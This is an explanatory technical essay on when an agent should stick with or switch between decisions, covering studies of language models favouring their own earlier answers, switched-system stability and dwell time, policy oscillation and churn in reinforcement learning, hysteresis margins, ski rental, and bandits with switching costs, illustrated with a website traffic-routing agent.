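Asking the model to be open-minded hardly helped. The average score was 0.075 with no special instruction, 0.072 with an instruction to think critically and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to its first view. Having two copies of the model argue opposite sides gave mixed results. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 debate scores differed reliably from zero and 12 were negative, although the estimates were noisy. On questions about whether a conference would accept a paper, all 18 were positive.

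Forecasting set-ups with a score near zero did slightly better than always predicting 50%, while those with a score of about 0.04 did worse. This is a correlation across set-ups, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

### Is it a mistake to keep a visible answer?

Kumaran and colleagues call a model's tendency to favor an earlier answer it can see a bias, and they are right about its effect on confidence. Gemma's first answer was a single letter with no written reasoning, so seeing it gave Gemma no reason to become more confident.

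A model's tendency to keep an answer it can see is easier to defend. When GPT-4o could see neither its answer nor any advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time. Those changes came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt, so nothing justified them. Showing the model its answer almost eliminated them. A second guess from the same model with the same knowledge is about as accurate as the first, so keeping the first loses little accuracy. It also avoids real disruption when changing the answer would require an agent to move a website's visitors.

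A model that sticks with its visible answer can keep a mistake it could easily detect. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two numbers was even, then replacing the model's correct answer with the wrong one and presenting it as the model's own. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was still reading the question and not just copying. But it left the wrong answer in place in about a quarter of trials, even though it could do the task perfectly.

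In another version, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it wasn't. If Gemma had treated a visible answer as evidence, an answer from a similar model should have counted for about as much as its own. But the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have weakened the answer's influence.

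*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* supports the idea that models favour an answer because it is their own. The six open models tested were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Their confidence estimates were more accurate when the prompt asking for them presented the model's answer as the user's. The website's agent could use the same method to review an old decision without favouring it.

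But an agent shouldn't discount an old answer that took more work than its new one. Suppose that in one call to the model, an agent spends an hour on the servers' error logs and chooses A, using a method that is right 85% of the time. In a later call, it takes a quick look, using a method that is right 70% of the time, and prefers B. If the two methods make independent mistakes, the odds in favour of A are (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.30 / 0.70), or about 2.4 to 1. A still has a 0.71 probability of being right, so the agent should keep it. If the agent instead repeats the full hour's work in the later call and still prefers B, the two results cancel out, and the trouble of moving the visitors is a good enough reason to stay with A.

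## How can switching between sound policies do harm?

Switching between policies (rules for what to do in each situation) can do harm even when the agent would succeed by keeping to either one. This happens when following one policy adds to the work left half finished under the other.

### Two backlogs

Suppose the website has ten jobs waiting on server A and ten on server B. Policy A finishes every job on server A and moves server B's jobs to A. Each moved job becomes two jobs, because someone has to undo the half-finished work before redoing it. Policy B does the reverse.

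If x₁ is the backlog on server A and x₂ the backlog on server B, one step of policy A turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 0), and one step of policy B turns it into (0, 2x₁). Written as matrices, the policies are

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

| Step | Policy A every time | Policy B every time | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 1 | 20, 0 | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |
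| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 40 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 80, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 160 |

Both A² and B² are zero, so either policy used alone clears any backlog in two steps. But AB, a step of B followed by a step of A, equals [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. An agent that alternates between them therefore quadruples the work every two steps.

An agent with accurate figures might still do this because it judges each policy halfway through. After one step of policy A, the backlog on server A has doubled from 10 to 20, which looks like failure. If the agent then tries policy B, it sees 40 jobs on server B and gives up on that policy too.

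Occasional switching does less damage. After the first step, all the jobs are on one server, so the agent clears them if it keeps its policy and doubles them if it switches. If it switches with probability s at each step, the expected number of jobs is multiplied by 2s each time. At s = 0.5, the expected number stays constant, although most runs finish quickly. After ten more steps, one run in 1,024 still has jobs, and their number has grown to 20,480.

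### Measuring the distance from the goal

The number of jobs is a poor guide to progress here, because it can rise while a sound policy is working. Engineers look instead for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that always falls while the agent keeps one policy. For policy A, one such measure is

V_A = x₁ + 4x₂

A step of policy A leaves 2x₂ jobs, all on server A, so the new value of V_A is 2x₂. The old value was x₁ + 4x₂, so V_A falls by at least half at every step. The matching measure for policy B is V_B = 4x₁ + x₂.

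Each policy has its own measure of distance to the goal, so the distance can jump when the agent switches policies. With 20 jobs on server A, V_A is 20 but V_B is 80. One step of policy B halves the distance from 80 to 40, and switching back to policy A raises it to 160. Each step halves the distance but each of these switches quadruples it, so the alternating agent keeps getting further from its goal.

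Control engineers call this kind of arrangement a switched system. It has several rules for how the state changes, and a signal that determines which rule applies at each moment. To find out how much switching such a system can stand, they need two numbers:

- The decay rate, 2λ₀. While the agent keeps a policy for a time T, that policy's measure shrinks to at most e^(−2λ₀T) of its starting value. (The 2 is there because these measures usually behave like the square of a distance, so the distance itself shrinks at rate λ₀.)
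- The jump factor, μ. When another policy takes over, the new measure is at most μ times the old one.

After N switches in a time t, the distance measure is therefore at most

V(t) ≤ μᴺ e^(−2λ₀t) V(0)

If the agent switches once every τ_D units of time on average, N is about t/τ_D and the bound becomes

V(t) ≤ e^((ln μ/τ_D − 2λ₀)t) V(0)

This shrinks to zero if the exponent is negative, which means that

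τ_D > ln μ / (2λ₀)

For μ = 4 and λ₀ = 0.5, the threshold is ln 4, or about 1.39 units of time. The table shows the bound after 10 units for an agent that starts at a distance measure of 1.

| Average time between switches | Switches | Upper bound on the distance measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0007 |

Waiting longer than the threshold between switches guarantees that the agent reaches its goal, but it isn't always necessary. An agent that switches every unit of time may still get there. In the backlog example, the measure of distance from the goal halves at each step and a switch can quadruple it, so the threshold is ln 4 / ln 2, or two steps. At exactly two steps, the formula guarantees only that this distance won't grow, but the agent has finished all the jobs by then.

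### A limit on the average

The simplest way to slow an agent down is a fixed dwell time, the minimum time it must keep a policy before another may replace it. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that a limit on the average is enough. They count the switches N between any time τ and any later time t, and require that

N ≤ N₀ + (t − τ)/τ_D

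Here τ_D is the average dwell time and N₀ is the chatter bound, which allows for some extra switches. Their main theorem covers any compact set of linear systems (every finite set is compact) in which each system by itself shrinks faster than e^(−λ₀t). For any slower rate λ, there is a finite threshold for the average dwell time. At or above it, the switched system still shrinks at rate λ, whatever the chatter bound.

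Their theorem states that the threshold exists but gives no formula for it. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give conditions that amount to a threshold of ln μ / (2(λ₀ − λ)) in the notation used here. With μ = 4 and λ₀ = 0.5, an agent needs an average dwell time of 2.77 for its distance to shrink at half the original rate, twice as long as it needs for the distance just to shrink eventually.

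In any period, the inequality allows an agent at most N₀ switches, plus one for every τ_D that passes. If the website's agent has a chatter bound of 3 and an average dwell time of one hour, it can move its visitors three times in quick succession during an outage, but no more than 27 times in a day.

Such bursts don't threaten stability, because a burst of N₀ switches multiplies the distance measure by at most μ^N₀, however long the agent runs, while the decay continues. The temporary damage can still be large. With μ = 4, five switches in a row can multiply the measure by 1,024 and the distance by 32, and the agent then needs about 6.9 units of time without switching to recover. Visitors to a website may leave before then, even though the theorem guarantees the recovery.

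An average limit on switching has an important advantage over a fixed dwell time, which makes the agent keep a failing policy until the time is up. Hespanha and Morse point out that the state of some nonlinear systems can grow to infinity during that wait. They also show that requiring a set margin before switching (hysteresis) can keep switching slow on average.

### A safe minimum can be an unsafe average

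An average dwell time of two hours can be unsafe even when a fixed dwell time of two hours is safe. Della Rossa and Tanwani showed this with two simple systems. In both, the state slowly spirals in towards the goal. The first system also stretches the state in one direction as it turns.

The combination is stable if the agent always keeps each system for at least 2.1 units of time. But suppose it keeps the first for 1.11 units, long enough for a quarter turn, and the second for 4.71 units, three quarters of a turn. Ignoring damping, the first stretches the distance from the goal by a factor of about 1.41. The second then returns the state to the direction in which the first will stretch it again. Damping over the whole cycle reduces the distance to about 78% of what it would otherwise be, so each cycle leaves the state about 10% further from the goal.

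This cycle has two switches in 5.82 units of time, so the average time between switches is 2.91, which is above the safe fixed minimum of 2.1. The harm comes from the timing of the short stay, and a fixed minimum would have ruled out that stay. For this pair of systems, Della Rossa and Tanwani calculated that any average above 5.47, or 2.6 times the safe fixed minimum, is safe regardless of the chatter bound.

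The result doesn't contradict the formula ln μ / (2λ₀), which covers both kinds of limit. But engineers can often prove that a shorter fixed dwell time is safe by calculating where the state will be when the waiting time ends, and that calculation doesn't help if the agent may switch earlier. Counting switches per day is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent's switching is safe, since two agents with the same count can get opposite results.

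### Acting on old readings

An agent can also oscillate because its information arrives late. Suppose server A has 100 too many visitors at 14:00 and at 14:10. At each check, the website's agent receives the figure from ten minutes earlier and moves that many visitors.

| Time | Actual excess on A | Figure the agent sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | 100 | 100 | Moves 100 away |
| 14:20 | 0 | 100 | Moves 100 away |
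| 14:30 | −100 | 0 | Nothing |
| 14:40 | −100 | −100 | Moves 100 back |
| 14:50 | 0 | −100 | Moves 100 back |
| 15:00 | 100 | 0 | Nothing |

From 14:00 onward, the excess in hundreds of visitors is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and this cycle repeats forever. Each correction would have been right ten minutes earlier. The agent would have fixed the problem in one move if its readings had been current.

One remedy is to correct only part of the deviation. If d is the deviation and k is the share that the agent corrects, then

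d(t+1) = d(t) − k d(t−1)

With k = 1, the swings continue at the same size, and with a larger k they grow. With k = 0.5, the excess goes 100, 100, 50, 0, −25, −25, −12.5, 0, so the swings die out. With k at 0.25 or less, the agent never overshoots, but it takes longer to respond to a real problem.

Longer delays call for smaller corrections. When the figures arrive two steps late, an agent that corrects the full deviation each time produces deviations of 100, 100, 100, 0, −100, −200, −200, −100, 100, 300, 400, and the swings keep growing. They die out only if it corrects less than about 62% of the deviation.

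A better remedy is for the agent to check its log. At 14:20, the log shows that it moved 100 visitors at 14:10, and the figure it has just received dates from before that move. It should subtract those 100 from the figure and take no further action.

### Reacting together

Agents can overshoot as a group even if each one reacts sensibly. Suppose 100 agents each send one unit of traffic to one of two servers, and the server with less traffic is faster. 60 agents start on server A and 40 on server B. All 100 read the same dashboard, which shows that B is faster, so the 60 agents on A move to B. B then has all the traffic, so at the next check all 100 agents move to A.

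Moving ten agents would have balanced the load, and any agent that moved alone would have been better off. But each agent acts before it can see what the others are doing, which is another kind of delay. Giving every agent the same dwell time would only make the group swing less often. Requiring a set margin wouldn't help much either, because the gap between 100 agents and none is larger than any reasonable margin.

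It helps to make the agents behave differently from each other. If each of the 60 agents on A moves with a probability of one sixth, about ten will move, usually between 4 and 16. To choose that probability, the agents need a rough idea of how many others there are. They could also check at different times, so that later ones see the results of earlier moves.

Reproducibility, which is usually an advantage, makes this problem worse. If ten copies of an agent always make the same choice from the same readings, they will all move at once, whereas copies that vary from run to run will spread out somewhat.

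### Oscillation during training

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a training method can switch back and forth between policies. Policy iteration, for example, repeatedly estimates how much reward the current policy will earn from each situation, then changes to the policy that looks best by those estimates. It ends at an optimal policy if the estimates are exact, but it may cycle between policies forever if they are approximate.

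*Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) gives an example with two situations. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, an agent in situation 1 can stay and earn 1 point per step, or move to situation 2, where it earns nothing and then returns to situation 1. Each step of delay cuts a point's value by 10%, so staying forever is worth 10 points. But the agent's value estimates depend on a single adjustable number, w. The estimate is always w for situation 1 and 2w for situation 2.

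Suppose the agent's policy is to stay. The method sets w to about 10, which gives situation 2 an estimated value of 20, although its true value is 9. Moving then looks worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 points and staying looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the method switches to moving. That policy earns nothing, so w drops to 0. Staying then looks worth 1 point and moving 0, so the method switches back to staying.

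Bertsekas explains such cycles by dividing the possible values of the adjustable numbers into regions. Each policy has a region containing the values at which it looks best. If evaluating a policy gives values inside its own region, the method stops. Otherwise it moves to another policy. There are finitely many policies, so if the method never stops, it must eventually repeat itself.

A method that settles on one policy has a better guarantee than one that keeps cycling. In the formulas below, δ is the largest error in the estimates and α is the discount (0.9 in the example). The policy a method settles on falls short of the best possible value by at most 2αδ/(1 − α), or 18δ. The limit rises to 2αδ/(1 − α)², or 180δ, if the method keeps cycling, though Bertsekas notes that this second limit tends to be pessimistic in practice.

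A method that stops oscillating can still end up with a poor policy. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes one problem in which each of two policies looks worse than the other whenever it is in use, so the method keeps switching between them. In another problem, the method settles permanently on the worse policy.

A method may also keep changing policies after its estimates have settled, which researchers call chattering. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes oscillation to estimates that straddle the boundary between two regions. Near a boundary, a tiny change in the estimates can change the policy. According to the survey, the policies involved may be poor, and there is often no way to check how far they are from the best one.

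### Overshooting

Wagner (2011) argues in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* that oscillation is a form of overshooting. In one of his examples, an agent must choose left and then right to get a reward, but the two situations look identical to it. If it always goes left or always goes right, it never gets the reward. Its best policy is to choose left or right at random with equal probability, which gets the reward a quarter of the time.

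Now suppose the agent nearly always goes left and occasionally tries right. It gets rewards only when it goes right at the second choice, so right looks better and the method switches to it completely. From then on, the agent gets rewards only when it goes left at the first choice, so the method switches back. Each switch jumps over the best policy, which lies between the two extremes. Wagner proved that these complete switches are equivalent to following the slope of improvement with steps of unlimited size.

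If overshooting is the cause, smaller steps should help, as they did with late readings. *Non-Deterministic Policy Improvement Stabilizes Approximated RL* (2016) describes a method called conservative policy iteration, which mixes the old policy with the one that currently looks best:

new policy = (1 − β) × old policy + β × best-looking policy

The method converges if β is small, but only slowly. Keeping old data can help too. *Approximate Kalman Filter Q-Learning for Continuous State-Space MDPs* (2013) attributes the "ping-ponging" of another popular method partly to that method discarding its information after every round, which leaves nothing to dampen the swings.

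These remedies can permanently limit how good a policy becomes. In *Optimistic Policy Iteration and Natural Actor-Critic*, Wagner (2013) studied methods that avoid abrupt switches by always keeping some randomness in their choices. He proved that a large group of them can never converge to an optimal policy, except in one unusual case. Designers of such methods often have to accept either a risk of oscillation or a policy that is never quite optimal.

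Researchers have also blamed oscillation for failures that probably had another cause. Policy iteration and similar methods scored only a few thousand points at Tetris, while a random search using the same 22 board features scored 600,000 to 900,000. Bertsekas suspected that the methods were oscillating between poor policies. Wagner ran several of them and saw mostly brief oscillations. Methods that took small steps also stopped improving early, which oscillation can't easily explain. He found that the calculations had become extremely sensitive to small numerical errors, and he considers this the more likely cause.

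### Churn

Modern systems estimate rewards with large neural networks, and their policies change far more often than most researchers expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two programs that learn to play Atari video games. After a single training update, the preferred action changed in about 9% of situations for one program and 6% for the other. At about 10% per update, a program that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action a million times in the average situation. The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change 10% of the choices, and the median guess was 1,000.

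Most of this churn doesn't improve the policy. In the game Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the program's choices after its score had stopped rising. Scores can stay high despite the churn because many choices, such as which way to steer while falling, make little difference.

Churn differs from the cycles that Bertsekas described. Those cycles arise because the estimates are too simple to fit the problem, so a larger network should reduce them, but Schaul and colleagues found more churn in larger networks. They think churn has two causes that must occur together: updates are noisy, and an update based on a few examples changes a neural network's output for all inputs. When they replaced deep learning with a simple linear method, churn dropped sharply.

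Some churn is useful, because a program that keeps changing its policy tries more things. Such programs normally explore by taking occasional random actions, but Schaul and colleagues found that one of them often learned just as well without them. When they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour, by having it act on an old copy of its network, its performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing that copy about once every 1,000 updates was enough to keep most of the benefit, so the program needed much less churn than its training produced.

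*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how errors can build up during training. Many programs train one network to estimate rewards and another to choose actions. An unintended change in the estimates pushes the choices in a wrong direction, and the changed choices then distort the next round of estimates. To limit this, the researchers added a training penalty for changing the networks' output on examples outside the current batch.

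The table shows average final scores on three simulated walking tasks, with six runs each. The program is PPO, a widely used learning method.

| Task | Standard network | Network four times wider | Wider network with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

The gains were less certain when a program learned from a fixed set of recordings. Penalizing changes in the policy raised the average score on five of six maze tasks and lowered it on the other, but several differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

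The two studies can be reconciled. Tang and Berseth reduced churn without eliminating it, and Schaul and colleagues had found more churn than exploration required. PPO also samples its actions from learned probabilities, so it can keep exploring even when its policy changes slowly.

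## How much better must an alternative be before an agent switches?

Hysteresis, the rule that an alternative must be better by a set margin before the agent switches, keeps measurement noise from causing constant switching. The right margin depends on how noisy the measurements are, what resources a switch uses and which mistakes the agent can undo.

Household thermostats turn the furnace on at one temperature and off at a higher one, such as 18°C and 22°C. Between those limits the furnace stays as it is, so at 20°C it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. With a single threshold of 20°C, a slight draught could make the furnace start and stop every few seconds.

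### A limit on the number of switches

Control engineers use hysteresis to choose between controllers for a machine whose properties they don't fully know. Each controller suits a different guess about those properties, and each guess has an error score that adds up how far its predictions have missed. A supervising program switches to the controller whose guess has the lowest score, but only if that score is lower than the current controller's by a large enough margin.

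Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, express the margin as a proportion. If σ is the current option, q is an alternative and s is an option's error score, the program leaves σ for q only when

(1 + h) s_q ≤ s_σ

With a margin h of 0.2 and a score of 100 for option B, the program switches from option A to B once A's score reaches 120. It switches back only when B's score is at least 1.2 times A's.

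If no score ever falls, the number of switches N between times t₀ and t has a limit:

N ≤ 1 + m + [m / ln(1 + h)] × ln[s_l(t) / s_min(t₀)]

- 1 + m, where m is the number of options, is a fixed allowance for the switches that can happen before the scores have grown.
- m / ln(1 + h) makes the limit higher when there are more options and lower when the margin is larger.
- s_l(t) / s_min(t₀) compares one option's final score with the lowest score at the start. The formula holds for any option l, so the one with the lowest final score gives the tightest limit.

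If there are two options and the lowest score grows tenfold, the program can switch at most 51 times with a margin of 10%, 28 times with 20% and 14 times with 50%. The length of the period affects these limits only through how much the scores grow.

The limit exists because an option's score must grow before the program can return to it. Suppose the program adopts A when A has the lowest score, 100. With a 20% margin, it leaves A only when A's score is at least 1.2 times that of the new option. The new option's score was at least 100 when the program adopted A, and it can't have fallen since, so A's score must now be at least 120. The program returns to A only when A again has the lowest score. Every other score must then be at least as high as A's, so A's score must rise by at least another 20% before the program can leave it again.

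The method goes back to *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control* (Morse, Mayne and Goodwin, 1992), which built on an algorithm published by Middleton and colleagues in 1988. The 1992 paper used a fixed margin rather than a proportional one. The main result, as Alhajri and Safonov summarize it in *Setting the Hysteresis Constant to Zero in Adaptive Switching Control*, is that switching eventually stops if there are finitely many options, no score ever falls and at least one option's score never exceeds some limit.

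A fixed margin of h can leave the program with an option that scores up to h above the best (lowest) score. Alhajri and Safonov also note that a margin slows the response to real changes. They found that the margin can be zero when the options form a continuous range and the score rises clearly on both sides of the best one, because small changes in the scores then cause only small adjustments. An agent that can send any share of its visitors to server A may therefore need no margin, even if an agent that must send them all to one server does.

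A proportional margin gives the same decisions if all the scores double, such as when evening traffic slows both servers. But it fails if the best score can reach zero, since any positive score would then trigger a switch. Engineers prevent this by adding a small constant to every score.

With noisy measurements, even the best guess keeps making errors, so its score grows forever. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, explains that engineers therefore let old errors lose weight, and that switching may then never stop. However, Hespanha and Morse calculated how slow it stays on average. If an error of age a counts for e^(−ra) of its original value, the average time between switches, apart from occasional bursts, is at least

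ln(1 + h) / (r m)

Suppose there are two options and old errors lose about 10% of their weight per hour (r = 0.1). A margin of 50% guarantees an average of about two hours between switches, and a margin of 10% guarantees 29 minutes. An agent that discounts old evidence faster needs a larger margin to guarantee the same average time between switches.

### Noise and delay

These guarantees describe the worst case. To see how a margin works under ordinary noise, suppose an agent measures at each check how much better the alternative is than its current option, and switches whenever the measurement exceeds the margin. The measurements vary independently around the true difference with a standard deviation of 1 unit (about 21 milliseconds for the website's servers).

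| Margin | Chance of a switch per check if the options are equal | Average checks to switch if the alternative is better by 1 | Average checks if it is better by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 44 | 2.0 |

Without a margin, successive choices differ half the time, so an agent that checks every ten minutes moves its visitors about 72 times a day for no reason. A margin of 2 reduces this to about three times a day. The agent then takes about an hour to switch to an alternative that is better by 1, but it still switches almost at once to one that is better by 3.

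That delay is often acceptable because a small improvement is worth little. With a margin of 2, the agent loses about 6 units while waiting 6.3 checks to make an improvement of 1, and about 4 units while waiting 1.2 checks to make an improvement of 3. With a margin of 3, it would lose about 44 units before making the smaller improvement.

An agent can detect small, lasting differences sooner by averaging its measurements. Suppose it decides only after every fourth check, using the average of the last four measurements. Averaging halves the scatter, so with a margin of 1 the agent switches between equal options in 2.3% of its decisions, or 0.57% per check. If the alternative becomes better by 1 at the start of a group of four, the agent takes 8 checks on average to switch. An agent that uses single measurements needs a margin of 2.53 for the same rate of needless switches, and then takes 16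 checks on average.

When an alternative is better by 3, an agent that averages its measurements takes 4 checks to switch, while one that relies on single measurements takes an average of 1.5. An agent could use both methods, with a large margin for single measurements and a smaller one for averages.

### Margins and timers

With a margin, the agent can leave a failing server at the next check, but a fixed dwell time makes it wait. The wait is most dangerous in the nonlinear systems that Hespanha and Morse warn about, whose state can grow to infinity before it ends. A system studied by Vu, Chatterjee and Liberzon, in *ISS of Switched Systems and Applications to Switching Adaptive Control*, shows how. The controller should keep a quantity y near zero. Apart from outside disturbances, y changes at the rate

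y² + pu

where u is the controller's push and p is an unknown number. Because p may be negative, the controller doesn't know which way its push will move y. If it guesses that p equals g, it pushes with u = −(y + y² + y³)/g.

Suppose the true value of p is 1. If the controller guesses correctly, the y² terms cancel and y changes at the rate −y − y³, so it shrinks towards zero. If the controller guesses −1, the rate becomes y + 2y² + y³, and y reaches infinity after 0.19 units of time when it starts from 1, or after 0.004 units when it starts from 10. So no fixed waiting time is safe for every starting point.

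Vu and colleagues proved that a suitable margin keeps y within limits whatever its starting value, provided that the disturbances are also limited. In their simulation with four possible values of p, a margin of only 2% was enough because old errors lost their weight very slowly. By the formula above, the average time between switches was at least 25 units, more than the roughly 11 their proof required. Because this requirement applies only to the average, the program can still switch several times in quick succession and drop a wrong controller as soon as its errors grow.

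Strong evidence can make an agent switch despite a margin, but not before a timer expires. This is usually an advantage of margins, but it also means a single bad measurement can cause a switch. If a network fault makes A appear to take 5,000 milliseconds, the agent will move to B under any reasonable margin. Requiring two such readings in a row would prevent most of these mistakes but require one more check. Unlike a margin, a timer also rules out very short stays, which can destabilize some switched systems.

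Timers also suit programs that need time to compare their options. Morse describes a program that keeps a controller for a set period, then records the current scores and works out which option is best before deciding whether to switch. He notes that the time spent on these calculations already reduces the need for a margin, because it limits how fast the program can switch.

### When switching has a price

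Even with perfect measurements, an agent shouldn't always move visitors to the better server, because moving them cuts off their connections. The move is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts long enough to make up for that disruption, and the agent may not know how long it will last.

Computer scientists study this question as the ski-rental problem. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (Cui and Dinitz, 2025) describes a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, without knowing how many days the season will last. A skier who rents at first, then buys on the day when another rental would bring the total rent to $b, never spends more than twice what the best choice in hindsight would have cost.

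If skis cost $1 a day to rent and $10 to buy, the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. This costs the minimum if the season lasts nine days or fewer, and $19 instead of $10 if it lasts longer. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (2026) gives the general worst-case ratio of the skier's cost to the minimum as 2 − 1/b and credits it to Karlin and colleagues (1988). Here b is the purchase price divided by the daily rent. Buying on any other fixed day has a higher worst-case ratio. A skier who buys on day 5 and then never skis again pays $14 instead of $5, and one who waits until day 20 pays $29 instead of $10.

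The rule for an agent is to switch once the accumulated loss from staying equals the loss from switching. Suppose moving the website's visitors would make them wait 60 minutes in total. If staying on the slower server adds 6 minutes of waiting between checks, the agent should move them after ten checks. If it adds 30 minutes, the agent should move them after two. As with a margin, the agent switches sooner when the problem is larger.

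A skier who chooses the purchase day at random, with suitable probabilities, can lower the expected cost to about 1.58 times the lowest cost possible in hindsight. But Cui and Dinitz cite earlier work showing that this method has a fairly large chance of doing worse than the fixed rule. Better information also lowers the ratio. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (2026) finds that when the skier receives random signals, the best possible ratio is about 1.48 if the skier doesn't randomize and 1.44 if the skier does.

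The new option usually has a running cost too. Server B, for example, also takes time to respond. Cui and Dinitz study this case, with a running cost of 1 per unit of time before the switch and *a* per unit afterwards, plus a one-time cost of 1 − *a* for switching. If the agent switches when the extra cost of staying reaches 1 − *a*, its total cost is at most 2 − *a* times the lowest possible in hindsight, or 1.5 times if the new option costs half as much to run. This guarantee is stronger than the factor of 2 for a new option with no running cost, because the timing of the switch affects a smaller share of the total.

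However, these guarantees assume that the agent switches only once and that the new option stays better. If A recovers just after the agent leaves it, the agent has spent resources on a switch it may soon want to reverse.

### Why uncertainty favours waiting

In the ski rental problem, the agent knows nothing about the future, whereas economists often assume that a firm knows how uncertain the future is. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product follows a random walk, meaning that it rises and falls unpredictably.

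Suppose a firm's production costs $100 a year, entering the market costs $1,000, leaving costs $200 and the interest rate is 5%. By a simple calculation, the firm should enter when yearly income exceeds $150, which covers production plus interest on the entry cost, and leave when income falls below $90, which is production minus interest on the exit cost. Dixit showed that it should wait for a higher income than this before entering and a lower one before leaving. Between Dixit's two limits, the firm should stay where it is, whether in the market or out of it. In his calculations, the gap between the limits was substantial even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

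Waiting is valuable because the firm may learn something that prevents a costly mistake. The website's agent can face the same choice. Suppose moving to B costs 10 units and B will save 1 unit an hour for the next 12 hours. The agent gains 2 units by moving now.

Now suppose B's advantage for the remaining 11 hours is equally likely to be 2 units an hour or nothing, and the agent will learn which in an hour. The average advantage is still 1, so moving now still gains 2 units on average. If the agent waits, it can choose to move only if the advantage turns out to be 2, which would gain 22 − 10 = 12 units. That happens half the time, so waiting gains 6 units on average.

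If the agent knows how much B will save, it should switch at once when the saving is more than 0.83 units an hour. If B's later advantage may turn out to be 1 unit higher or lower than expected, the agent should switch at once only when the expected saving is at least about 1.6 units an hour.

More uncertainty doesn't always widen the band. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* examines a broader class of price movements and finds that the band tends to widen as entry and exit costs grow, but that the effect of volatility depends on the source of the uncertainty. When shocks last longer, well-established firms are more likely to leave. An agent has similar grounds to treat a failing disk, which is a lasting problem, differently from a backup that will soon end.

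### Seeing only the current option

Waiting also has no value if the agent learns nothing in the meantime. An agent that measures only the server it is using can't find out whether the other one has improved unless it switches. Researchers call this a bandit problem and measure performance by regret, the agent's total loss minus the loss from the best single option in hindsight.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies how regret grows in the worst case. Over T rounds with losses between 0 and 1, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee without switching costs grows in proportion to √T. If each switch costs 1, it grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. If the agent can see how every option performs in each round, regret stays in proportion to √T even with switching costs.

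Deciding whether to switch is hard when the losses of all the options rise and fall together. If server A gets slower in the evening while an agent is using it, the agent can't tell whether A has a problem or servers A and B are both busy. The agent learns most by comparing measurements taken just before and just after a switch, but each comparison requires it to switch.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains where the exponent comes from, using a version of the problem in which losses can drift outside a fixed range. Suppose one of two options is better by about T^(−1/3) per round, which is 0.01 when T is a million rounds. The agent needs on the order of 10,000 switches to identify the better option, and each switch adds one unit of loss, for a total of about 10,000 units. If it makes far fewer switches, it can't identify the better option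 and loses around 0.01 per round, which also adds up to about 10,000 units.

A simple method comes close to the best guarantee by keeping the same option throughout each block of 100 rounds. A million rounds contain 10,000 blocks, so the agent switches at most 10,000 times. A standard bandit method that treats each block as a single round with a loss of up to 100 adds regret of about 100 × √10,000, or another 10,000.

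Gan (2026) proved in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that keeping one option throughout each block isn't the best method. With a fixed number of options, the best guarantee grows as (T / log T)^(2/3), slightly slower than T^(2/3). Gan's method switches at most four times within each block, at random moments. It compares averages over 1, 2, 4 and more rounds on each side of a switch, so the measurements nearest the switch count the most. Because the result leaves out constant factors, it doesn't show how much an agent would gain in a day of 144 checks.

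Real servers are rarely this difficult. Dekel and colleagues note that if measurements vary independently around fixed averages, an agent can find the best of k options with at most k − 1 switches by trying each for long enough. If the website's agent can send a test request to B without moving its visitors, it can compare both servers at every check, which is likely to help more than a better switching rule.

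Methods that ignore switching costs can be a poor choice for an agent that is penalized for each change. Dekel and colleagues proved that for any bandit method whose regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, some sequence of losses makes the method switch in almost a constant share of rounds.

### A different margin in each direction

If one mistake is reversible and the other isn't, the agent needs different thresholds for leaving an option and returning to it. Suppose A saves 3 units a day compared with B if A's disk is healthy, and costs 3 units more if the disk is failing. Moving costs 1 unit in either direction, and p is the probability that the disk is failing.

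An agent on A should leave when 3p − 3(1 − p) > 1, which means p is above 67%. An agent on B should return when p is below 33%. The two thresholds are equally far from 50%.

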